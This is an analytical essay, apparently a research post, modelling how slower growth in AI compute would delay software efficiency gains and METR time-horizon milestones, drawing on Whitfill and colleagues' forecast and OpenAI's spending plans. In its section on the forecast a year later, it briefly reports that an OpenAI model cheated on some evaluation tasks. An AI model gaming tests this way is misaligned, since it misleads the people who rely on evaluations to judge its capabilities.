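*A* is software efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. *R* is the research input, such as the number of researchers or the amount of experiment compute, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when more research is done at once. Doubling research doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.

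The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Its effect is easier to see in the growth rate, which is dA/dt divided by *A*:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ ÷ A^β

If β is zero, a steady research effort produces the same percentage gain every year. If β is positive, A^β keeps rising, so the same effort produces ever smaller percentage gains. With β equal to 1, for example, steady research adds the same absolute amount each year. Software efficiency might go from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, growing by 100%, then 50%, then 33%.

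Software can therefore keep improving at a constant percentage rate only if research keeps growing. R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which means that in the long run:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of R

In the reference case, software gains 0.48 orders of magnitude a year and computing power gains 0.40, so if experiment compute is the only research input, λ ÷ β is 1.2. Once growth in computing power has dropped to 1.3-fold a year, software growth eventually drops to 1.37-fold a year, which is the same proportional drop when both are measured in orders of magnitude. Whitfill and colleagues use a similar link between compute spending and software in their forecasts.

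λ and β are hard to estimate separately from past data. Erdil and colleagues illustrate this with 67 years of data on American productivity and the number of researchers. The two series rose together so closely that the 67 data points provide only about as much information for separating the exponents as three would. AI has the same problem, because computing power, research staff and software efficiency have all grown quickly at the same time.

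### Experiments, researchers or both

The effect of a spending cut depends on what *R* contains. If only researchers matter, a developer that keeps hiring loses nothing when its experiments shrink. If only experiment compute matters, hiring can't help. A common compromise is the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the two:

R = (experiment compute)^γ × (research staff)^(1−γ)

With γ at 0.5, halving experiment compute reduces the research input by 29%.

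The table shows what happens when growth in computing power suddenly falls from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year. It assumes that λ is 1, that research staff keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, and that software was tripling every year before the slowdown.

| Research depends on | Software growth in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1,000-fold milestone arrives after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold | 5.1 years | 1.6 years |
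| Staff and experiment compute equally | 2.6-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.0-fold | 7.2 years | 3.7 years |
| Experiment compute alone | 2.4-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 9.5 years | 6.1 years |

Even in the last row, the delay is more than two years shorter than if software immediately slowed in proportion. Software slows gradually because the experiments that developers can still run keep producing improvements, and the missing growth in experiments takes years to add up. If λ is 0.5, software slows even more gradually, and the delay in the last row shrinks to 4.5 years.

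The assumption that hiring continues fits a law capping data centers better than an investment slump, because developers that lost their investors would probably cut staff too.

Cobb-Douglas also assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can make up for lost experiments, is 1. It would be zero if staff couldn't replace computing power at all, and higher than 1 if replacement were easier. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate it from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024.

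Whitfill and Wu's two methods gave opposite answers. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies responded by using much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means a developer could replace lost computing power with staff fairly easily. But as models grew, an experiment close to the size of the best models became more expensive, even relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was about zero.

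The data are too weak to settle which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. OpenAI's spending that year suggests a very different ratio, since final training runs took only about a tenth of its R&D compute budget. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

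The second method measures research by how many near-frontier experiments a developer can run, which depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute. Cutting both by the same percentage would leave that number unchanged. So a developer that cut experiments to protect its training runs would slow its software progress, while one that also trained smaller models might not.

### Methods that pay off at scale

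The best evidence that software progress depends on the size of training runs comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT and Olin College. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They began by removing improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more computing power it needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings gave a factor of 21.7, but together the improvements saved only a factor of 7.9 because their benefits overlapped. Even after adding published estimates for methods they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

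The missing gains seem to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. The most important is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the study's trend value for notable AI models in 2023, implies a 352-fold gain from switching to the Transformer.

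Developers also gained by correcting how they split training compute between larger models and more text. This correction, known as the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, makes little difference in small runs but gave a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain that the study reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarizes the study's first version, gives 91% at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the scale it uses for 2025.

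This means that software can appear to improve when it hasn't changed. Suppose developers had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and never found another improvement, but had kept enlarging their training runs. Their software would seem to get better every year when compared with an LSTM, even though it was no better than the previous year's Transformer. If training runs had stopped growing, this apparent progress would have stopped too.

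*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how large this effect might be. The study's first version implies that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with training runs growing as they did, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every seven months in the first case and every 13 months in the second, so fixing the size of training runs roughly halves the speed of progress.

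If half of the software growth in the reference case depends on larger training runs, the slowdown in computing power delays the 1,000-fold milestone by 3.7 years. The delay is the same as in the table's middle row, but the cause is different. In this case, researchers find as many ideas as before, though the ideas help less because training runs are smaller.

Forethought is cautious about extending the result to the future. Most of the 155-fold gain at a fixed size came from the switch to the Transformer, so progress could be much slower without another invention like it. But each larger scale may also bring new methods within reach, and today's scale could offer more of them than past scales did, so a developer whose chip count stopped growing might still find many improvements. A delayed discovery may also be worth more when it comes, which would let developers make up some of the lost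 progress once growth resumed.

The study's largest numbers also depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³, a million times more. The post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested six of the field's more than 40 innovations and left out many used by advanced Chinese models. The untested methods could add to the gains available at a fixed scale, or their gains could also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a model for each word. The studies found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grow with computing power, whereas Gundlach and colleagues counted a constant twofold gain.

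### How much comes from data?

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers filter out poor text, pay experts to write new material and use existing models to generate more.

Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining training methods published in each year from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using the newest data and methods together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, about half the threefold growth in the reference case.

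*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar conclusion from a single case. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. Seven years later, a small project called nanochat matched it on one set of tests for $73, about 1/600 of the cost. The post's guess is that better data contributed a factor of 8, cheaper hardware 6, better learning methods 5 and engineering optimizations 2.5.

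If data matters this much, software could keep improving during a chip shortage, since people can write and select training material without larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that AI capabilities improved over the year before its 2026 review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. But developers spend billions of dollars on data, and an investment slump could reduce that spending too.

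The gains from selecting better text may also shrink as models grow. Patel and Han, who used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, suspect that small models benefit more from careful selection, while large ones can learn from almost anything. Most of the datasets they tested were selections from the same collection of web pages, and developers can only refine a fixed collection so far.

### Can small experiments find large improvements?

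A method that helps only in large training runs could still take little computing power to discover. If small experiments can reveal it, a developer with fewer chips would find it anyway.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) divides improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. From published results, it estimates that the Transformer, which it classes as compute-dependent, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 20 to 50. Mixture-of-experts designs, also compute-dependent, cut it by a factor of 7 to 11, and typical compute-independent changes by a factor of about 1.7.

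They then tested five methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model less efficient but did almost no harm to the larger one. This fits the theory, but neither method beat the ordinary model at either size, so the experiments did not show the large gains the theory predicts at scale. The compute-independent methods together saved a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one, although their name suggests the savings should be similar at both sizes.

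Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, concludes from this work that the most valuable improvements required a great deal of computing power to develop and validate. A commenter on the forum version of the article objected that the first version of the study had tested only one compute-dependent method, multi-query attention, which mainly makes finished models cheaper to run, while the experiments measured only training. The commenter also pointed out that researchers originally demonstrated the Transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and multi-query attention with about 10¹⁹ FLOP each, or roughly an hour on a single H100, which was then a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's hardware.

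That objection is strong against the claim about discovery but weaker against the claim about validation, because researchers have to decide which of many promising ideas to use in an expensive run. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Careful extrapolation can help, as when OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller. Josephson adds that leading developers' "small" experiments may now use hundreds of H100s.

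*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers the most direct evidence that many discoveries need little computing power. Barnett identified 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used in the research papers that introduced them. About half would still have been possible if every project had been limited to the computing power used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips at once. A quarter used a negligible number of calculations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics.

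However, the innovations that need substantial computing power are using more of it over time. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, the number of calculations grew about 2.5-fold a year. The amount of hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year across all innovations. If these trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will use about 1,000 H100s, and one that needs substantial computation will use about 10²⁴ FLOP.

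That is still a small amount for a leading developer. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁴ calculations in less than half an hour at 40% of their maximum speed. Even in a severe slump, a developer could therefore run any one such project, but it might not be able to run as many. If each project needs 2.5 times as much computing power every year while the developer's total grows only 1.3-fold, the number it can run falls by almost half each year. However, some of the growth in computing power per project probably comes from researchers using more chips because they have them.

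Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and research that companies keep secret, so they understate the computing power developers used for each innovation. They may still overstate how much was needed, since researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller tests and abandon bad ideas sooner.

### DeepSeek and borrowed ideas

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of progress on limited hardware. American export controls restricted the Chinese company DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, and it trained the model on H800s, a weaker version of the H100. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on better chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. Sanderson and colleagues judge DeepSeek-V3 to be at least as good.

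The models used different data and chips, so better methods don't explain all of the elevenfold difference, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. The comparison also leaves out earlier experiments. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers can make progress only through larger training runs.

DeepSeek relied largely on research done elsewhere. Only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from the company, and that share may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work. The Transformer came from Google, as did much of the early work on mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek added its own way of reducing the memory a model needs and its own version of mixture-of-experts. Sanderson and colleagues classify the most valuable methods it used as compute-dependent.

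DeepSeek therefore shows how well one developer can do with few chips while others have many. In a worldwide spending slump, every developer would be short of chips and have fewer new results to borrow. A company that fell behind could still learn from the leaders, but the leaders would have nobody ahead of them to copy.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In a comment on Josephson's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that software would improve about half as fast if developers had the same researchers but a fifth of the computing power.

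The estimate uses a Cobb-Douglas function in which research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power. Cutting computing power to a fifth then slows research by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A survey used in the AI 2027 forecast implies an exponent of 0.43 instead of 0.5, which gives a factor of 2.0. If AI systems did all the research, the same cut would also mean fewer AI researchers. The formula then gives a factor of 3.3, which Greenblatt rounds up to about 3.5 because experiments might matter more in that situation.

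These factors describe the speed of software progress right after a loss of chips. If the chip fleet then grew as before, software growth would gradually return to its old rate, because the slowdown would have left researchers more easy discoveries to make. Under the assumptions in the table's middle row, a one-time fivefold cut in chips would eventually delay milestones by about a year and a half, compared with ten months if software were unaffected.

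In a comment on *Slowdown After 2028*, Greenblatt also guesses, with low confidence, that if computing power and hiring stopped growing but nobody lost any chips or staff, the pace of software progress would take two or three years to halve. Developers who are expanding rapidly probably use their chips and staff inefficiently, so they could keep making progress for a while by using them better. For a similar reason, Greenblatt expects that a sharp slowdown in computing power by 2029 would not obviously slow AI progress until 2031 or 2032.

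The ideas production function gives a similar answer. After research inputs stop growing, the rate of software growth halves in:

1 ÷ (λ × earlier growth of R)

years, with growth measured in natural logarithms. Computing power growing 2.5-fold a year has a logarithmic growth rate of 0.92. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.5 and no contribution from hiring, progress halves in about 2.2 years. But at Anthropic's recent pace of fourfold growth a year, it would halve in 1.4 years, because a developer that has been expanding faster has more growth to lose. Greenblatt's guess is longer than that, which is reasonable only if developers have a lot of waste to eliminate.

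### How strong is the link?

The elasticity of software progress with respect to experiment compute is the percentage change in the speed of software progress when experiment compute changes by 1%. It is 0 if only researchers matter, and 1 if only computing power matters and λ is 1. Greenblatt's main estimate is 0.5.

Both extremes look unlikely. Barnett's low-compute innovations and DeepSeek's results are hard to explain if progress depends on computing power alone. But developers spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which would be a strange choice if experiments contributed little. An elasticity of 0.25 to 0.75 fits the evidence reasonably well, but this range is a judgment because nobody has measured the elasticity by taking chips away from researchers. With the table's other assumptions, it implies a delay of 2.6 to 4.9 years for the 1,000-fold milestone. Smaller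 training runs could add to the delay if new methods depend on scale as much as the Transformer did.

The speed of software progress before a cut is almost as uncertain. Epoch AI's 2026 review lists central estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold a year for methods that mostly measure pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The error ranges of the estimates it charts run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. One common method assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, and correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth. A simpler comparison implies slower growth, of two- to fivefold a year, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge.

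Uncertainty about how fast software has been improving has little effect on how quickly software progress would slow in percentage terms, because the formula for the halving time doesn't include software's growth rate. But it greatly affects how much progress would be left. With an elasticity of 0.5, the slowdown in computing power would delay the 1,000-fold milestone by 3.7 years if software had been improving threefold a year, but by only 1.4 years if tenfold.

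## What does the main model of a compute slowdown predict?

In the most detailed published forecast of a compute slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues treat experiment compute as the only input to software progress, so slower compute growth eventually slows software progress in full proportion. They conclude that if growth in R&D compute halves, growth in METR's time horizon halves too. When they apply the model to OpenAI's spending plans as of September 2025, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than it would without the slowdown.

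### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model starts from two trends. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's R&D compute also seems to have grown at a steady rate. Nobody publishes figures for that compute, so Whitfill and colleagues estimated it for 2018 to 2025 from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. They had to guess which chips OpenAI used, how busy those chips were and what they cost.

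The first assumption is that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

time horizon = F(training compute × software efficiency)

*F* can be any smooth function. Taking logarithms and looking at yearly growth gives:

growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency)

Here *e* is an elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. It has not yet been assumed constant, so it could change as models improve.

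The second assumption is the ideas production function, with experiment compute as its only research input. In the long run, software then grows λ ÷ β times as fast as experiment compute. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of R&D compute, all three grow at the same rate, and the equation becomes:

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

Since the horizon and R&D compute both grew at constant rates, *e* must have been constant as well. That is only possible if *F* is a power law, in which each doubling of the horizon takes the same multiple of effective compute. If *F* stays a power law, the past ratio of the two growth rates also applies to the future:

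future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

For OpenAI, R&D compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, doubling about every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. If compute growth slowed to 1.8-fold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon would double every 14 months.

The past data alone don't show that compute caused the growth; that claim comes from the two assumptions. The growth rates of any two steady exponential trends have a constant ratio, and OpenAI's staff also grew quickly in the same years.

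### A test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *e* is constant with two model families that each come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If *e* is constant, models built with the same methods but different amounts of training compute should lie on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. The lines for different model families should be equally steep.

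They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. For Qwen, they inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks by estimating how long each benchmark's tasks take people and finding the horizon that would produce the model's score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that when only an overall score is available, this method can be far off for horizons much longer or shorter than the benchmark's typical task.

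A single slope fits the 30 data points well. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, the shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. But the largest models did somewhat worse than a straight line predicts, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size varied. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual training compute with the least compute that could have achieved the same training loss, a measure of how well the model predicts text. This raised the share of remaining variation explained to 94.9%.

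The estimated elasticity is about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. The 1,000-fold milestone used in earlier calculations corresponds to a horizon about 23 times as long as today's. A horizon of one work week would grow to a little over five months.

Whitfill and colleagues call the results broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, because they cover only two model families and the line bends slightly. They also note that the test can't distinguish their model from others with a constant elasticity. The test also doesn't show whether software progress depends on experiment compute, which greatly affects the forecast. With their value of 0.95 for λ ÷ β, halving the growth of R&D compute would slow the horizon's growth by only 26% if software progress were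 unaffected.

The power law may also be too simple. Fithian found an easy stretch between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and leading AI models passed through it during the years that the slowdown model is based on. Past growth of the horizon may therefore be a poor guide to how much compute later doublings need.

### Why harder milestones slip more

In OpenAI's 2025 projection, computing power grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues after 2030, and that computing power per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025.

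A milestone that arrives before the slowdown isn't delayed. For later milestones, the delay grows with the amount of progress still needed when the slowdown begins. Suppose progress continues at full speed for two years and then falls to a third of that speed. Each year of full-speed progress still needed at that point takes three years, which adds two years to the delay.

These round numbers come close to the published delays. In the table, the one-week horizon is three years away at full speed. A month of work is a little over four times as long as a week, so a one-month horizon arrives about 14 months later at the seven-month doubling time. Horizons at 80% reliability are roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%, so they reach the same length about 16 months later.

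| Milestone | Years away at full speed | Years away with the slowdown | Delay in the example | Published delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week, 50% reliability | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| One month, 50% reliability | 4.2 | 8.6 | 4.4 | 4 |
| One month, 80% reliability | 5.6 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 7 |

Diminishing returns lengthen the delays for the same reason. Because the largest models fell below the straight line, Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve in which *e* declines as compute grows. The curve fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and raises the delay at the one-week horizon from two years to seven. In the example, the delay would grow by the same amount if diminishing returns moved the one-week horizon from 3 to 5.5 years away at full speed. Two of those years would pass before the slowdown, and the remaining 3.5 years of progress would take 10.5 years, seven more than at full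 speed.

Whitfill and colleagues therefore regard their main delay estimates as a lower bound if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase. There is also reason for caution about all the estimates, because a slight bend in a line fitted to 30 data points more than triples one of them.

### If researchers matter too

The model's most obvious omission is research staff. Whitfill and colleagues address this in an appendix, using an earlier estimate that staff account for about two-thirds of the research input at OpenAI and computing power for the rest. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. They calculate that if hiring continues at that pace, halving the growth of R&D compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They conclude that adding staff to the model makes little difference.

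But the correction depends on how fast computing power was growing. Their formula gives 45% if R&D compute had been growing about eightfold a year, much faster than the roughly 3.3-fold a year their data imply for OpenAI. When computing power grows more slowly, a larger share of the progress comes from hiring. The table applies the formula to slower growth and deeper slowdowns.

| Yearly growth of R&D compute, before and after | Horizon growth that remains, computing power only | Horizon growth that remains if hiring continues |
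|---|---|---|
| 8-fold, then 2.8-fold (half) | 50% | 55% |
| 3.3-fold, then 1.8-fold (half) | 50% | 58% |
| 2.5-fold, then 1.6-fold (half) | 50% | 60% |
| 2.5-fold, then 1.3-fold | 29% | 43% |
| 2.5-fold, then no growth | 0% | 20% |

If growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold but hiring continued, a given increase in the horizon would take 2.3 times as long as before, compared with 3.5 times in the main model. That difference is large for a distant milestone.

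Whitfill and colleagues also argue that hiring would probably slow along with computing power, because the same investors pay for both. If the two slow in proportion, the original result holds. They may not slow in proportion if the cause is a law that limits data centers, because developers would still be free to hire.

### How quickly software slows

The model also skips the period in which software progress adjusts to slower growth in computing power. Whitfill and colleagues justify this by pointing out that software approaches its long-run growth rate with a half-life of only months. They expect the half-life to be slightly longer in a slowdown. In the ideas production function, it is:

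half-life in years = 0.69 ÷ (λ × growth of experiment compute)

with growth in natural logarithms. If λ is 1 and experiment compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the half-life is seven months, as they say. But if growth falls to 1.3-fold, the half-life is 2.6 years, and if λ is 0.5, it is 5.3 years. For a severe slowdown, the model therefore makes software slow too soon, which added more than two years to the delay of the 1,000-fold milestone in the earlier calculation.

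### Moving chips from experiments to training

The model holds the split of R&D compute between training and experiments fixed. Whitfill and colleagues show that this causes no error if compute for both uses grows at the same rate, or if the developer splits its R&D compute in proportion to what each use contributes to the growth of effective compute. They find both cases plausible.

The second case is hard to reconcile with how developers use their chips. With λ ÷ β at 0.95, training and experiments contribute almost equally, so each should get about half of R&D compute. But final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, a share that Whitfill and colleagues use in their own calculation of the effect of diminishing returns.

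Shifting chips to training would therefore make the slowdown milder at first. Suppose growth in R&D compute falls from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year, but the developer keeps its training runs growing 2.5-fold. Compute for experiments then grows 1.2-fold in the first year. At these rates, the horizon in the model grows at 61% of its old rate, compared with 29% if training and experiments slow equally. The developer could keep shifting chips for about three and a half years before training took all of its R&D compute. A forecast that ignores this shift may be right about the long run but predict the slowdown several years too early.

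### AI systems as researchers

The model also excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips. It assumes that computing power is the only input to research, so adding millions of AI researchers would not speed up research. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable and say their forecast holds only until such a singularity begins, if it ever does.

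AI systems can speed up research well before that point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research was probably the main reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, labor of some kind was limiting progress at Anthropic, contrary to the slowdown model's assumption.

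### The forecast a year later

Time horizons have grown much faster than in the model's baseline. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, and doubling every seven months would have brought OpenAI's best model to about 10 hours by November 2026. That month, Kinniment and colleagues published an update in which recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could do tasks that take people about a work week, and horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The seven-month trend would have reached one work week around the start of 2028, and the slowdown forecast reaches it two years later.

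The trend had begun to speed up before Whitfill and colleagues published their forecast. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. For comparison, a doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days.

Individual time-horizon measurements are now very uncertain. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's previous test took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks, so its measured time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either number robust.

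The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Comparisons with earlier results are less certain, though, because METR's November update added much longer tasks.

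More computing power explains little of the acceleration. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year, so if it still grew at the same rate as R&D compute, OpenAI's R&D compute would also have had to grow about tenfold a year. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, which would give a doubling every six months, and its spending on computing power roughly tripled in 2026. The rest of the acceleration must have come from something the model leaves out or holds constant, such as better training methods and data, a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), or AI systems that help with research. The acceleration is also evidence against the version of the model with diminishing returns, which predicts that the horizon will grow more slowly unless computing power grows faster.

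None of this tests the model's central claim, because compute growth hasn't slowed yet. A test would require observing how the horizon changes when R&D compute grows more slowly.

### OpenAI's new spending plans

OpenAI has also raised its planned spending on computing power since 2025. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. A July presentation put computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 through 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*), though Stan cautions that part of the increase may come from a broader definition. OpenAI also expects to burn about 80% more cash in 2026 than it had earlier forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

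Even the larger plan implies a slowdown. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount. To total $856 billion over the five years at a steady growth rate, its spending would then have to grow about 65% a year. With price-performance improving 30% a year, computing power would grow 2.1-fold a year. Under the model, the horizon would then grow at 64% of its 2019–2025 rate and double every 11 months, provided that R&D kept its share of the total.

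Spending probably won't grow that steadily. Steady growth would take it to about $365 billion in 2030, more than the $350 billion of revenue that OpenAI projects for that year. But an earlier 2026 forecast, reported by The Decoder, showed OpenAI generating $39 billion of cash in 2030. Both can be true only if spending rises faster at first and levels off before 2030, which would make the slowdown later but sharper.

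Such projections change quickly. The Decoder compared three successive forecasts, in which OpenAI's expected cash flow for 2029 went from a surplus of about $12 billion to a deficit of $8 billion, then a deficit of $51 billion. A delay estimate based on any one of them may be out of date within months.

### What the delay would be from today's starting point

Faster progress shortens the delays even if the model is right about the effect of computing power, because more milestones arrive before the slowdown. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach one month at 50% reliability in mid-2027. If growth in computing power didn't slow until 2028, the four-year delay would disappear.

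That conclusion depends on METR's scale. Naam extrapolates METR's data to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company is 1/133 of that, or about 12 minutes. By that estimate, a one-month horizon on real work is almost ten doublings away.

The next table shows the delay in reaching a one-month horizon at 80% reliability from each starting point. As in the earlier example, the assumption is that progress runs at full speed until the start of 2028 and then at a third of that speed. For METR's tests, the starting point is a one-week horizon at 50% reliability in November 2026.

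| Starting point | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests | 0.4 years | 2.9 years |
| OpenAI's internal work | 3.2 years | 8.7 years |

The same slowdown produces delays ranging from five months to almost nine years across the four cases. Since OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than the extrapolations, the slower doubling time is probably the better guide for real work. The delay is therefore likely to be much longer for what AI can do inside a company than for its performance on METR's test.

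## How do revenue, capability and investment affect one another?

Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's spending plans as given and worked out what they implied for capability. But those plans depend on capability, because OpenAI expects to pay for much of its computing power from revenue, which depends on what its models can do. If a spending cut makes the models less capable than planned, revenue will probably fall short too, and OpenAI will have less to spend in later years.

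The delays calculated so far leave out this loop. In theory it can turn a small loss of funding into a large one, but it can also keep investment going when outside investors lose interest.

### Three equations

A simple model of a developer that rents its chips needs one equation for each link:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × software efficiency

revenue = k × (effective compute)^m

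next year's spending = s × revenue + outside funding

When effective compute rises by 1%, revenue rises by *m*%. The constant *k* sets how much revenue the developer earns at a given level of capability, and *s* is the share of that revenue it spends on computing power.

Suppose at first that there is no outside funding and that *s* and *k* stay the same. Measured in orders of magnitude, spending then grows as follows:

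next year's growth in spending = m × (this year's growth in spending + growth in price-performance + growth in software efficiency)

If *m* is below 1, spending growth settles at a steady rate. In the reference case, improvements in chips and software together add 0.59 orders of magnitude to effective compute each year. With *m* at 0.32, which means that a tenfold increase in effective compute roughly doubles revenue, spending ends up growing 1.9-fold a year, as the reference case assumes. It would grow 1.4-fold a year with *m* at 0.2 and 3.9-fold with *m* at 0.5. If chips and software stopped improving, spending would gradually level off.

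If *m* is 1 or higher, growth speeds up every year until the developer runs out of customers, chips or electricity.

Spending can also shrink. When competitors catch up, prices fall and the same capability earns less, so *k* falls. With *m* at 0.32, spending eventually shrinks if *k* falls by more than about 35% a year. A developer that stopped releasing better models could easily lose revenue that fast if its competitors kept improving theirs.

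### How lost funding feeds on itself

Suppose customers and investors each provide half of a developer's money, and the investors leave permanently. Spending drops to half of what it would have been. If revenue stayed on its original schedule, later milestones would arrive about four months late, the same delay as after any one-time halving of computing power.

But the models are now less capable than planned, so they earn less. Spending falls further below its old path, and the next models are weaker still. Measured in orders of magnitude, each round of losses is *m* times as large as the one before. Adding up all the rounds gives:

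delay with the loop = delay without the loop ÷ (1 − m)

The delay grows from four months to six when *m* is 0.32. It grows much more if software progress also depends on computing power, because every round of lost revenue then slows research as well. The table shows the eventual delay in years.

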